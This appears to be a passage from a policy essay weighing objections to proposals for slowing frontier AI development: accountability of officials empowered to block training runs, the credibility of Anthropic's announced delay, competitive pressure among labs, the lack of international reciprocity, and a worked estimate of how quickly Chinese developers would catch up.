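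Others distrust the people who would be in charge. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, says that Amodei writes pages about making AI trustworthy and nothing about the officials who would have the power to switch it off. According to Freedom Bunker, he also thinks that rules for companies with large legal teams will let those companies write the rules and shut out newcomers. Limiting the duties to the largest developers partly answers the complaint about newcomers, but not the one about officials. Blocking training is a far greater power than demanding reports, and Le Pogam is right that the officials who hold it need to be bound by published criteria and subject to appeal.

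Tech Trenches objects on different grounds, arguing that voluntary slowing may not be real. Anthropic says it moved the start of its next training run from November to January, but no outsider saw the original date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough for the run to begin. The delay is more believable because the company also reported it in its October stock market prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. Evaluators working inside the companies could settle such questions, but Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. He also fears that a company could satisfy a duty to write risk reports without revealing much.

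Competition is the most practical objection. Google released four Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing its delay. Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that slows alone can lose its position within a year. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that companies commit to a safe speed, with an exception if that would put them behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception is reasonable for one company, but if each regards the others as less cautious, all of them will use it. A law covering every American developer would remove this problem within the United States.

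One country's countercyclical rule for AI would not by itself bind developers abroad. Basel's reciprocity rule makes foreign banks hold the countercyclical capital buffer on their loans in a country that has raised it, but AI has no similar agreement. A government could require foreign developers to meet its minimums before selling there, but that would have little effect on a developer with enough customers elsewhere, or on a model that anyone can download.

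Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. How much this helps depends on how far Chinese developers rely on American work. Suppose the United States leads by nine months, both countries' models improve by 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and American developers then slow to half that speed. If Chinese developers keep their old speed, they catch up in 18 months. If they slow by a quarter because they have less to copy, catching up takes three years. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Under either assumption, American developers would gain some of that time by giving up their lead.
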